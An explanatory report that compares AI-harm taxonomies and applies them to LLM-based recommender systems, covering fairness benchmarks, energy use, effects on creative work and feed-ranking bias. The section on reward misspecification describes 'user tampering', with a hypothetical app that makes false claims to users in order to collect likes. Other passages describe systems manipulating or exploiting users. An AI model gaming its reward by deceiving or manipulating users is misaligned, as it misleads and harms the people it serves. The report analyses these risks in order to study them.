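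Each entry has an example, marked as real or hypothetical. Fraud and disinformation, which were anticipated risks in 2021, now had real examples, including scammers who imitated the voice of someone the victim trusted. Code for cyberattacks was still marked as hypothetical, but not long afterwards the revised text of Solaiman and colleagues cited research showing that groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China were using LLMs in cyber operations.

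The larger change was a separate scheme for evaluation, with three layers. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. An evaluator could study this kind of misinformation at each layer:

- Capability: can the model make a convincing picture of an explosion that never happened?
- Human interaction: do people who see the picture believe it, and does a label saying "AI-generated" change their minds?
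- Systemic impact: what happens to markets, or to trust in the news, when such pictures are common?

A test at one layer can't replace tests at the others. A model might make very realistic fakes that fool hardly anyone because every copy is clearly labelled. A crude fake might do great damage if it appears on a day when people are expecting an attack. The layers are independent of the six areas, so an evaluator can test for discrimination or privacy problems at all three.

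Weidinger and her co-authors gathered every evaluation they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most covered capability alone. Three-quarters dealt with text, four evaluations with audio, and none with video. Discrimination was relatively well studied, with 83 evaluations of representational harm, but they found little on age, religion, disability or social class. These counts are three years old, so they can't show which tests exist in 2026.

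### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Merging lists by hand becomes impractical when there are dozens of them, and the same word may mean different things in different lists. "Privacy" can refer to keeping a model from leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected the taxonomies in *The AI Risk Repository* to try to bring order to them. Their searches found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, using software that learned from their decisions to put the most promising records first, and kept 43 documents. Experts' suggestions later brought the total to 74 documents, which contain 1,725 risks.

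To sort the risks, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to place each risk in it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They started from a 2022 version of Weidinger's list because it was widely cited and unusually comprehensive. Six of their seven "domains" come from it:

| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | MIT AI Risk Repository |
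|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Representation and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | Privacy and security |
| Misinformation | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Human-computer interaction | Human autonomy and integrity | Human-computer interaction |
| Automation, access and environment | Socioeconomic and environmental | Socioeconomic and environmental |
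| – | – | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The seventh domain includes many of the risks that didn't fit elsewhere. It covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems, and accidents or conflicts among several AI systems. The 2021 team had excluded some of these kinds of risk as too far off. More than three-quarters of the 74 documents now mention something in this domain, though only 3 per cent mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues also had to add subdomains for attacks on AI systems, races between developers and failures of regulation. The seven domains have 24 subdomains, and the average document covers eight.

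Some of the documents were about how risks arise and had no categories of outcome, so the team built a separate causal taxonomy. For this they adapted a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had sorted the ways in which an AI system might become dangerous. Their version records three things about each risk:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: was it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
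- Timing: did it occur before or after the system's release?

Each question also has an "other" option, for risks that are unclear or fall between the two answers. A fake news story written by an LLM is classified as human, intentional and after release if a campaigner used the LLM to write it, but as AI, unintentional and after release if a chatbot produced it unprompted.

The documents attribute 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. They place 62 per cent after release and 13 per cent before it. These figures count entries in lists, so they don't show how likely or how serious anything is. The 74 documents also include several related lists by Weidinger and her co-authors, so one risk can count more than once. A single researcher coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether people outside the team would sort them the same way.

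The MIT AI Risk Repository opened in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The fourth and latest version, released in December 2025, added nine documents, including taxonomies for robots and for AI systems that do scientific research.

Researchers now use the categories to sort more than risks. MIT researchers worked with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, to classify more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, among other features (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). In April 2026, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery released a tool that connects the risks with governance documents and reported incidents (*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, 2026).

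Even with a shared vocabulary, subdomain numbers can differ between sources. In the March 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers, so a citation that gives only the number could lead readers to the wrong risk.

### One piece of bad advice in three taxonomies

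Suppose Maya takes twice her usual dose of a sedative and feels faint. She asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor, and it wrongly tells her to sleep it off. If her video app had played a clip with the same advice, the clip would have counted as inappropriate content under Milano and colleagues' list. In the taxonomies for generative models, the chatbot's advice could fall under several other categories.

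In the 2021 list, the advice belongs under misinformation harms, which include material harm from false or poor information in fields such as medicine. Weidinger and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a chatbot blames the symptoms of an aneurysm on a hangover. They attribute the error to the model, which assigned a high probability to a false sentence.

None of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base-system categories is about factual error, so Maya's case has to go in the part on society. The best place is probably trustworthiness and autonomy, which includes overreliance on answers that sound authoritative or that people need in a hurry. But Solaiman and colleagues mention medical advice under inequality, marginalisation and violence, where they discuss vital services that work worse for some groups. If the chatbot would have sent Maya to hospital had she written in English instead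 of Portuguese, her case belongs there.

In the MIT repository, wrong medical advice from a chatbot fits most naturally under human-computer interaction, because the subdomain on overreliance and unsafe use mentions medical emergencies. However, the misinformation domain also covers false beliefs that lead to physical harm. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but they put each risk in the single most relevant one and follow the source's wording. "Chatbots give wrong medical advice" would therefore probably go under misinformation, and "patients rely on chatbots in emergencies" under human-computer interaction. The causal entry might also change, from a risk that an AI system causes to one that arises between the system and its user.

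The choice of category affects what a developer does next. A company that treats Maya's case as misinformation will try to make its model's answers more accurate. If it treats the case as overreliance, it will also need to find out when people stop checking those answers, and greater accuracy could make overreliance worse. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to depend on it.

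## Which categories carry over, and which are new?

Four of the six recommender categories (content, privacy, autonomy and fairness) have clear equivalents in the list of 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues published for language models in 2021. Filter bubbles and other social effects appear there only in passing, and opacity isn't on the list.

The table adds the nearest category for generative recommenders. Most entries in that column are headings from the chapter on societal harms in *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo and colleagues, September 2024). The term "sanitization" comes from *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026). It refers to cases where a model describes harmful material in harmless terms.

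| Recommender systems, 2020 | Language models, 2021 | Generative recommenders | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate content | Toxic language; misinformation | Disinformation and misinformation; sanitization | The system can write harmful content itself, or hide it behind a pleasant description |
| Privacy | Information hazards | Privacy | The model's training text and the user's conversations become sources of leaks |
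| Autonomy and personal identity | Human-computer interaction harms | Manipulation and persuasiveness | The system can argue as well as select |
| Opacity | None | Interpretability and auditability | A recommendation may not follow from any recorded behaviour |
| Fairness | Discrimination and exclusion | Fairness and societal bias | Bias can come from pretraining, later training and instructions |
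| Social effects | Mentioned under disinformation | Filter bubbles and echo chambers | The system can make content to fit a user's opinions |

The content row has changed more than its labels have. A conventional recommender passes on harmful material when a filter fails to recognise it. In a generative recommender, a model may first write a caption for each item, which other parts of the system then rely on. Herlihy and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a photograph of used syringes and told it to "use a positive, uplifting tone where possible". It wrote a caption about joining a movement for a cleaner planet and left out the syringes. Without that instruction, it described discarded bottles, used syringes and scattered trash. A safety filter that reads only the first caption gets no information about the syringes, so an instruction meant to keep the site pleasant makes the photograph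 more likely to reach users. The example shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

Personal identity seems to have disappeared from the newer lists, but a version of the problem remains. De Vries worried about categories that mean nothing to the people in them. A language model learns familiar social categories from its training text and may apply them to people who never mentioned them. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for fashion suggestions for a 25-year-old stock trader, it recommended men's clothes. In another of their illustrations, someone searches for "bi pride outfit ideas" and gets shirts with the gay pride flag. These users would understand the category, but it is the wrong one. The 2021 list puts a similar problem, "exclusionary norms", under discrimination. One example is a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with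 children.

### The five additions of April 2024

In their April 2024 review, Deldjoo and colleagues kept all six recommender categories and added five problems, with one sentence on each and no figures:

- **Out-of-domain bias.** LLMs use knowledge from outside the recommender's own data, which brings in social biases that existing tests don't easily detect.
- **Environmental cost.** LLMs need a great deal of computing power.
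- **Displaced workers.** Automating the creation and selection of content may cost people their jobs in journalism, creative writing and content moderation.
- **Manipulation.** The systems may be "susceptible to manipulation" and may affect users in unexpected ways.
- **Hyper-personalisation.** Tailoring recommendations very closely to one person may have drawbacks, which the review doesn't spell out.

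The entry on manipulation is ambiguous. A system that is susceptible to manipulation is one that other people can manipulate, as when a hotel owner writes a description to fool the model. But the more common worry is that the system will manipulate its users. In 2020, Milano and colleagues had already covered manipulation of the system under social effects and manipulation of users under autonomy.

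### The September 2024 list

The book's chapter on harms is the nearest thing to a merger by the people who made the original lists. Its authors include Silvia Milano, who led the 2020 article on recommenders, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked on both the 2021 list for language models and the 2023 typology for image generators. The chapter announces "seven key areas" but then numbers eight:

1. disinformation and misinformation
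2. manipulation and undue persuasion
3. safety risks from reward misspecification
4. interpretability and auditability
5. fairness and societal bias
6. filter bubbles and echo chambers
7. broader socio-political implications
8. privacy

Seven of these have their own sections. "Broader socio-political implications" doesn't, although the conclusion returns to public discourse, social cohesion and democracy. Environmental impact and displaced workers don't have sections either, and the section on fairness doesn't discuss bias from pretraining separately. Hyper-personalisation no longer has its own entry, but it recurs in several others.

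Reward misspecification is the one area without a counterpart in the April review. Developers train a system to maximise a score, which may be a poor substitute for what they want. A news recommender meant to give readers a balanced range of news may promote polarising stories if its score is based on engagement. The chapter also describes "user tampering", in which the system interferes with the feedback that determines its score. Suppose the video app that Maya watches at night could make its own clips, and learned that it got more likes if a soothing voice said that people who press "like" sleep better, whether or not they did. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that a system able to produce new content could disguise such behaviour more easily.

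Reward misspecification doesn't fit well with the other categories because it is a cause of harm, while filter bubbles, for example, are an outcome. A polarised news feed could go under either, or under misinformation. Reward misspecification isn't new to writing on recommenders, since Seaver's "captivation metrics" are an example of it.

### Three ways to be new

An addition to the 2020 list can be new in one or more of three ways. It can describe an outcome for people that none of the six areas covers, a new cause of an outcome already on the list, or harm to a group that the discussion of that outcome left out. "New" here means new to the list, since a harm can exist for years before anyone categorizes it.

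*Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems of evaluating these systems more simply, into old ones that generative models make worse and entirely new ones. Bias, privacy and cost are in the first group. The second includes invented items, explanations that contradict each other, and persuasion. But according to the 2024 book, which has three of the same authors, researchers had long worried about persuasion and manipulation by conventional recommenders, and generative models make the problem worse.

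Persuasion can reasonably be classified as either a carried-over harm or a new one. The outcome is old, because a person still ends up with something they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, but the means are different. Separate questions about outcome and cause can record both facts, whereas a single question about whether the harm is old or new forces the classifier to choose between them.

Even with three answers, whether a harm counts as new depends a good deal on how precisely the outcome is described. If a chatbot sends a traveller to a resort that doesn't exist, the outcome is new when described as "an invented resort" but old when described as "a useless recommendation". Almost anything is new if the description is detailed enough, so for a comparison with the 2020 list it makes sense to describe outcomes about as broadly as its six areas do.

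**Out-of-domain bias is a new cause.** As with the job site that shows women fewer engineering posts, the outcome is the same whether the bias comes from old clicks or from pretraining. Herlihy and colleagues reach a similar verdict. They write of "novel causal drivers" of harms that are already well studied, and describe four:

- Training on text from the web teaches a model the prejudices in that text.
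- Later training rewards helpful answers, which may lead the model to guess confidently about a user it knows little about.
- Instructions in the prompt can have side effects. When a user searched for "outfits for women 50+", and the prompt told GPT-4o not to mention sensitive attributes, it proposed searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style". This dropped the age that the user had asked for.
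- People or LLMs who judge the results may overestimate how well they can speak for a group, and treat its members as if they all wanted the same thing.

Only the first of these is strictly bias from pretraining. Even with a model trained on perfectly balanced text, an operator could lose the words "women 50+" by adding a well-meant instruction. The term "out-of-domain bias" is therefore too narrow for what generative models add to the fairness category.

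The usual measures can also miss differences in the reasons a model gives for its advice. When asked for travel advice for two users named Ali and Michael, GPT-4o told both to inform their banks. It told Ali that this would prevent the bank from freezing his accounts, and told Michael that it would prevent access problems. A measure that compares only the recommended actions would find no difference.

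**Manipulation also has a new cause.** The outcome was already on the 2020 list, but without the definitions that the 2024 chapter adds. A nudge is easy to resist and fits the person's preferences. Manipulation is harder to resist, and exploitation goes against the person's preferences. Maya's app nudges her if it suggests at midnight that she go to bed. It manipulates her if it keeps her in a conversation she finds hard to break off, even one about how to sleep better. It exploits her if it uses her worries to sell her pills she doesn't want.

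The new means of influence are content written for one person, small changes of emphasis over many exchanges, and conversation that builds trust. Experiments are needed to establish whether these influence people more than a ranked list does.

**Hyper-personalisation is also mostly a new cause of an existing harm.** A generative recommender can always make more agreeable content for a user, whereas a conventional one is limited to what other people have made. The result, less exposure to anything else, was already on the 2020 list.

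Environmental cost and the loss of work are different, because none of the six areas covers them.

### Energy

Environmental damage from computing is a new outcome on the list, and it affects a new group: people who may never use the recommender. It could have fit in the 2020 grid because it lowers the well-being of society at large.

Conventional recommenders could also harm the environment. Pappalardo and colleagues mention higher carbon dioxide emissions among the possible effects of recommenders. They also cover navigation apps, which can cause congestion when too many drivers take the same route. These harms come from what people do with the advice, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily make them worse, although the energy needed to produce the advice does depend on the model.

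Weidinger and colleagues classed this cost as an observed risk in 2021. It includes electricity, water for cooling data centres, and the manufacture of hardware. They expected that running language models would use more energy than training them. As evidence, they cited Amazon's claim that running finished models accounted for 90 per cent of the demand for machine learning in its cloud, and Nvidia's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent of the total workload. These are company figures from before ChatGPT, and they cover machine learning of every kind, so they can't show how much energy a generative recommender uses in 2026. But they do suggest why the energy used in training can be a poor guide to the total:

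total energy = energy for training + (number of requests × energy per request)

A recommender can receive an enormous number of requests, because people get recommendations without asking for them. Suppose Maya's app has a million clips and 10 million users, each of whom gets 50 recommendations a day. An LLM that writes a description of each clip would run a million times in total, while one that chooses every recommended clip would run 500 million times a day. The runs differ in length, so energy use won't be exactly proportional to their number, but it depends heavily on where the model sits in the system. The operator can also reduce energy use by using a large model only to produce training data for a smaller one.

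Conversation raises the cost further because expenses add up over several turns, and a design in which several models call one another is more expensive still (Deldjoo et al., 2025). High costs can also make other harms harder to detect. According to the 2024 book, some models may be too expensive to offer to enough users for a reliable trial, which would leave the operator with less evidence of how they affect people.

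Weidinger and colleagues warn that making models more efficient may not reduce energy use and could increase it, because developers may respond to cheaper training by training larger models. Economists call this Jevons's paradox.

Weidinger and colleagues appear less certain about environmental harm in their 2023 list than in their 2021 one, because they label the 2023 example, a net increase in carbon emissions from widespread use of the models, "hypothetical". But a net increase is harder to establish than energy use, because it requires estimating what people would have done without the model, and a chatbot might replace anything from a web search to a car journey. An operator that replaces an old ranking system with an LLM has an easier comparison, because it can measure the electricity each uses for the same feed.

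### Writers, journalists and moderators

The loss of creative work is a new outcome, but it affects a group already on the 2020 list, providers, who include writers, illustrators and video makers. Milano and colleagues considered providers' interest in reaching an audience when they discussed fairness, and they assumed that a recommender needs providers.

A generative recommender may not need human providers. For example, a sleep doctor posts sound advice on Maya's app. If the app detects that people like calm medical advice at two in the morning, it can generate its own and play that instead. If the app halves every human provider's audience, the usual measures of provider fairness won't detect the loss, because they only compare one group of providers with another.

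Copyright may not protect people whose work a model imitates. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described how a model could produce work different enough from an original to be legal but similar enough to replace it. They compared this to "patent-busting", in which a company makes a drug with the same effect as a patented one without infringing the patent. They also saw a possible benefit, because more people might get access to educational and creative material.

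Their evidence at that stage was a set of imitations, such as stories in the style of Terry Pratchett and poems in the style of Maya Angelou. These show that a model can imitate a writer, but not that any writer lost income, and they classed the risk as anticipated. By 2023, they listed lower pay and precarious conditions for illustrators and sound designers as a real example, but they still considered it hypothetical that AI-generated work would make artistic styles more alike.

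Ranking can add to the loss. Herlihy and colleagues cite research by Dai and colleagues suggesting that LLM-based search systems may rank LLM-written text above other text. A journalist could then compete with cheap machine-written articles and also appear below them in the results. Journalism also includes choosing stories, and conventional recommenders could already do some of that. The 2020 list therefore seems to have overlooked a harm to editors that didn't depend on generative models.

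Content moderators are a new group, because they neither supply the items nor receive the recommendations. Their work was already being automated by 2021, when Weidinger and colleagues reported that language models were detecting up to 95 per cent of the hate speech that social networks removed. That figure leaves out hate speech the networks never found, so it doesn't mean that the models could replace moderators almost entirely.

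It is also less obvious that the change harms moderators. They look at disturbing material for hours, and some may be better off without the job if they can find other work. However, developers need people to label such material so that models can learn to recognise it, and the 2023 list gives these workers' exposure to toxic images and sound as a real example of harm. A moderator who loses a job at a social network might do much the same work for a company that prepares training data.

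The total effect on employment is hard to predict. Weidinger and colleagues cited projections by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that automation would reduce the number of customer service workers by 2029, while demand for translators would grow rapidly despite translation software. They thought widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that AI would create a few well-paid research jobs and many poorly paid jobs checking model outputs. Those judgements date from 2021, when the models were far weaker, and they concern language models in general.

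A recommender's operator could collect direct evidence by recording what share of recommendations go to work made by people and how much those people earn from it. The 2024 chapter recommends long-term studies of users' beliefs and behaviour, but it has no section on work, so it doesn't propose anything similar for providers' incomes.

### What the language-model lists leave out

Someone who started from the lists for language models would miss other harms. The 2021 list has no entry for how a system divides attention among the people and businesses that depend on it. That omission is understandable, because most language models at the time had no catalogue to choose from. But a chatbot that suggests three hotels in Lisbon leaves out hundreds of others. The social and economic entries in the 2023 list have the same gap. They cover artists whose work a model copies or replaces, but not artists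 whom a system never recommends.

LLMs may make this harm worse. Deldjoo and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that models trained on internet text may favour whatever is already popular there. An LLM may be able to recommend a new hotel from a description alone, which should help with the cold-start problem. But an LLM that relies only on its training text cannot recommend a hotel that opened last month.

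In the 2021 paper, Weidinger and colleagues briefly compare chatbots to recommender systems, especially when developers optimise both for the same measures. Citing Milano and colleagues, they warn that chatbots might polarise users or reduce their well-being. Both harms affect the person who receives the recommendation, so the comparison leaves out providers, much as the earlier literature on recommenders did.

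The other main omission from the 2021 list is a category for feedback loops, which play a part in three of the 2020 areas: opacity, fairness and social effects. The 2021 list does mention filter bubbles, as existing loops that disinformation could make worse.

Weidinger and colleagues' main concern about time is "value lock-in", in which a language model keeps repeating the norms of the period when its training text was written, even after society has changed. This is nearly the opposite of the concern about conventional recommenders, which can do harm because they keep adjusting to their users.

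A generative recommender can do both. Suppose its LLM favours a few Lisbon hotels that were popular in its training text. Travellers book them and post reviews, and a later model trained on those reviews learns that people choose these hotels. This loop is slower than the one in a video app, and it can run through several companies, none of which has records of the whole process. Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) describe a related loop in which bias can grow when developers train new models on text produced by older, biased ones.

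Research on these effects has been uneven. Pappalardo and colleagues' 2024 survey lists concentration, inequality, echo chambers and polarisation as outcomes for social media, online shops and navigation or travel services, but not for generative AI. For generative AI, it lists the diversity of output and "model collapse", the deterioration of a model over time. This difference reflects what researchers had measured by then, and doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on inequality or polarisation. An auditor using only a list for language models might check whether each answer about Lisbon was accurate, polite and unbiased, but never count which hotels the chatbot named over a year.

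## What is out-of-domain bias, and how is it measured?

Out-of-domain bias enters recommendations through a model's pretraining rather than through the recommender's own record of user behaviour, so it can affect first-time users.

Suppose Keisha and Emily each open a restaurant app for the first time. Its collaborative filter has no ratings from either, so it shows both the same popular restaurants. It can treat them differently only if they have rated something, or if the operator collects a detail such as gender and the filter finds a pattern in what other customers of that gender liked. Either way, any bias comes from the app's own records.

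If the app uses an LLM, bias can appear in the first answer:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a vast body of text. In that text, certain names, places and jobs appear more often alongside certain tastes and prices.
2. These patterns help with prediction, so the model learns them along with grammar and facts.
3. Keisha asks the app to book a table and gives her name. The model works out its answer from the whole request, so the name can affect which restaurants it lists.
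4. The app has no record of what Keisha likes, so nothing in her history can outweigh the association.

### Names and restaurant prices

Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) found this kind of effect in an early test, reported in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*. They took BERT, a pre-ChatGPT language model trained on 3.3 billion words of English, and trained it further on Yelp reviews from seven North American cities until it could match a description to a restaurant. Then they gave it requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Keisha?", changed the name, and recorded the top 20 recommendations each time. The requests expressed no preferences, and the system had no user history.

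Of the recommendations in the cheapest of four price bands, 69 per cent came from requests with names common among black Americans, and the other 31 per cent from requests with names common among white Americans. Without bias, the split would have been about even. This doesn't mean that 69 per cent of the restaurants recommended for the first group of names were cheap. Race had a stronger effect on price than gender did. Requests with men's names got more recommendations for places that serve alcohol, and requests with women's names got more for desserts.

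The system's recommendations also changed with remarks about other people and places. It recommended gay bars more often for "my brother and his boyfriend" than for "my brother and his girlfriend". It recommended more expensive restaurants, on average, to users who said they were on their way to a law office or a synagogue than to users who mentioned a convenience store or a mosque. These users had asked only for a restaurant, though some couples might be glad to hear about a gay bar.

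The experiment can't establish how much of this bias came from pretraining, because BERT was also trained on Yelp reviews, and reviewers may have mentioned certain names or places more often when they wrote about cheap restaurants. Results for the most expensive restaurants differed between cities, which suggests that local reviews had some influence, although few restaurants were in that price band. Shen and colleagues point out that if the bias comes from the reviews, developers could hide people's names in them before training, whereas bias from pretraining may be much harder to remove.

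### The FaiRLLM test

One way to rule out the recommender's own data as the source of bias is to test a model never trained on it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, did this with a test called FaiRLLM, which measures fairness to the people who receive recommendations. They couldn't use most existing measures, which need a predicted score for each item and a fixed set of items to choose from. Yao and Huang's value unfairness, for example, compares predicted ratings with true ones. ChatGPT only writes a list of titles, and any title might appear on it.

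The test has four steps:

1. Ask for a list without mentioning a sensitive attribute: "I am a fan of" a certain director, "please provide me with a list of" 20 film titles. This gives the neutral list.
2. Ask again with one attribute added, such as "I am a female fan" or "I am an African fan".
3. Measure how similar each new list is to the neutral one.
4. Average the results for each group over many directors, and compare the groups.

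The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = number of items on both lists ÷ number of different items on the two lists together

Suppose the lists have ten films each. The list for women shares 6 films with the neutral list, so the two lists contain 14 different films between them, and the similarity is 6/14 = 0.43. The list for men shares 8, which leaves 12 different films and a similarity of 8/12 = 0.67. Two further measures summarise the differences between groups:

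SNSR = highest group similarity − lowest group similarity

SNSV = standard deviation of the group similarities

SNSR and SNSV stand for "sensitive-to-neutral similarity range" and "sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance", although SNSV is a standard deviation, not a variance. Higher values of either mean more unfairness. In the example, SNSR is 0.67 − 0.43 = 0.24. With only two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR, here 0.12. With more groups, SNSV depends on all of them, while SNSR depends only on the two extremes.

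Similarity to the neutral list matters because that is the list people get when they don't reveal their background. If it closely resembles the list for Americans but not the list for Africans, an African user who doesn't mention their background gets recommendations much like those the model gives Americans.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with 500 popular singers and 500 directors, and with eight attributes. They set ChatGPT to choose the most probable word each time, so that chance would play as little part as possible. These are some of the Jaccard results for films:

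| Attribute | Most similar group | Least similar group | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.5733 | 0.3803 | 0.1931 |
| Race | 0.4908 | 0.3250 | 0.1658 |
| Gender | 0.5451 | 0.4586 | 0.0865 |
| Religion | 0.4057 | 0.3405 | 0.0651 |
| Body type | 0.5401 | 0.5327 | 0.0075 |

For race, this means the most similar group's list shared about 13 of its 20 films with the neutral list, and the least similar group's list shared about 10. The gaps were smaller for music, where the largest was 0.0554, for religion. Zhang and colleagues also used two measures that account for the list's order, and these changed the ranking of the attributes slightly. By one of them, race had a wider range than country.

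In most cases, the groups whose lists differed most from the neutral list also face disadvantage in society, such as Africans in the comparison of continents. The difference remained when the attribute was misspelt. Lists for an "Afrian" or "Africcan" fan were less similar to the neutral list than lists for a fan whose "American" was misspelt. The lists for Africans and Asians were also further from the neutral list than the lists for Americans when the prompts were in Chinese.

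In the Chinese version, similarities for films fell sharply because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles at random. The method can count the same film as two different films if one list uses its English title and the other its Chinese title, so a low similarity may not mean that the model recommended different films.

A more basic problem with the table is that SNSR measures whether the lists for different groups change by different amounts, but not how much they change. Mentioning a religion altered the film lists more than mentioning a race did, yet religion has a much smaller SNSR because all the religious groups' lists changed by similar amounts. If every mention of religion replaced all 20 films, every similarity would be 0 and so would SNSR, which would count as perfect fairness. Readers therefore need the similarities as well as SNSR. Calling the fan either fat or thin replaced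 about 6 of the 20 films, so part of the change for every attribute may come from adding any adjective.

In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and again reported gaps between groups. But for the two measures that depend on order, all 32 figures for films are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published three years earlier for ChatGPT's music lists. Two models recommending different things wouldn't agree to four decimal places, so this is presumably a copying error, and the table is weak evidence about Gemini until somebody corrects it.

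### When is a different list unfair?

The main objection to FaiRLLM is that a different list may reflect a real difference in taste. If women in some country watch different films from men, a recommender that takes gender into account might serve many of them better. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) therefore argue in *CFaiRLLM* that a test should measure whether people lose anything when the list changes.

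Their example is a user who has enjoyed comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the request adds that she is female, most of the recommended titles differ from those on the neutral list, but both lists have two films she likes. Under FaiRLLM, this change would count as a sign of unfairness, but Deldjoo and Di Noia wouldn't count it as one. When the request says she is a female teenager, the list stays close to the neutral one but has none of the films she likes. This list does better on FaiRLLM's measure, although it is worse for her.

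To apply the idea, they took 150 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and described each user to a GPT model by means of ten films the user had rated. They held back the user's later ratings. After getting lists with and without the sensitive attributes, they removed every film that didn't match the user's later preferences, and calculated the similarities again. The results below are for gender, when the ten films were the ones the user had rated highest:

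| | Men | Women | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommended films | 0.6760 | 0.6125 | 0.0635 |
| Only films the user liked | 0.0681 | 0.0529 | 0.0152 |

The experiment doesn't show that the model treated people more fairly than FaiRLLM would suggest, although Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that much of the apparent unfairness disappears when a test looks only at films people liked. The gap shrinks to about a quarter of its original size, but the similarities shrink to about a tenth, so the gap grows from 9 per cent to 22 per cent of the men's figure. When the ten films were a random sample of the user's history, even the absolute gap grew, from 0.0010 to 0.0210.

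The measure also captures the user's loss imperfectly, because it compares which films the user liked on the two lists rather than how many. Suppose the neutral list has two films that a woman likes, and the list for women has two others that she likes just as much. She has lost nothing, but the similarity is 0. Counting the films she likes on each list would measure the loss more directly.

Any such count depends on knowing what people like, which a viewing record shows only in part. A film the user would have loved but never came across counts as a bad recommendation. If an earlier recommender rarely showed women science fiction, their later ratings will contain little of it, and a model that doesn't recommend it to them will look accurate. This is Yao and Huang's observation bias again, here affecting the test as well as the system.

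Two other findings call for some caution. Gaps were usually largest when the request combined attributes, as in "young adult female". This may be partly chance, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six small groups tends to be wider than the gap between two large ones. Which model looked fairer also depended on the measure. GPT-3.5's lists changed less than those of a newer, smaller GPT-4 model when the request mentioned a sensitive attribute, but the newer model had smaller gaps when the test counted only items that users liked.

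Deldjoo and Di Noia argue that deleting words such as "female" from requests may not prevent this bias, because people's choices and ways of writing can reveal the same information, as the names did in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

The neutral list may itself be unfair, because a request that omits gender doesn't necessarily produce recommendations that suit men and women equally. In *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness in Large Language Model Recommender* (2024), Deldjoo and Nazary argue that the choice of reference list affects what counts as unfair. They separate tests that add a sensitive attribute from tests that leave it out, and compare the recommendations with a target set in advance, such as men and women getting equally many films they like. Someone has to choose and defend that target, whereas FaiRLLM in effect uses the model's default answer as the standard.

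### Which posts do LLMs pick?

FaiRLLM and CFaiRLLM concern fairness to users. An LLM that ranks a social media feed can also be unfair to the people who write the posts, and it can affect public debate by favouring some kinds of post over others. Pagan and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six prompts and posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. One prompt said only "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get likes and comments, inform people, or start a debate.

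This makes 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. For each one, the researchers drew 100 random posts from a pool of 5,000, asked the model for the best ten, and repeated this 100 times. The models considered 540,000 posts, which is the number of "selections" the paper reports, and picked 54,000. They saw only the first 200 characters of each post, with nothing about its author or popularity. They also had no information about who would read the feed, so any preference had to come from the prompt or the models' training.

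The researchers then compared the chosen posts with the pool on 13 features, using R², the share of the variation in a feature that goes with being picked. An R² of 0 means that the picks look like the pool. The largest values, averaged over all the combinations, were:

| Feature | R² |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.055 |
| Topic | 0.023 |
| Toxicity | 0.017 |
| Author's political leaning (X only) | 0.013 |

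These effects are small, in that about 95 per cent of the variation in polarisation was unrelated to the models' choices, but they aren't negligible. An R² of 0.055 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between chosen posts and the pool. On X, posts in the pool averaged 0.45 for polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chosen posts averaged about 0.20 higher. The difference was about half as large on Bluesky and Reddit, where the pool averages were already above 0.8.

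All three models leaned the same way under nearly every prompt. The request for debate had the strongest effect, as one would expect, but the prompt that only asked the models to rank the posts had the second strongest. An operator who gives no instructions about content will therefore not get a neutral selection.

It is less clear what the polarisation score measures. The same classifier produced the scores and sorted the posts by topic, and each platform's average score almost equals its share of posts about news and social concerns (0.45 and 45 per cent on X, 0.80 and 78 per cent on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82 per cent on Reddit). The score may therefore largely reflect whether a post is about public affairs. If so, the main finding would be that LLMs prefer news to posts about daily life, which is much less worrying than a preference for divisive posts.

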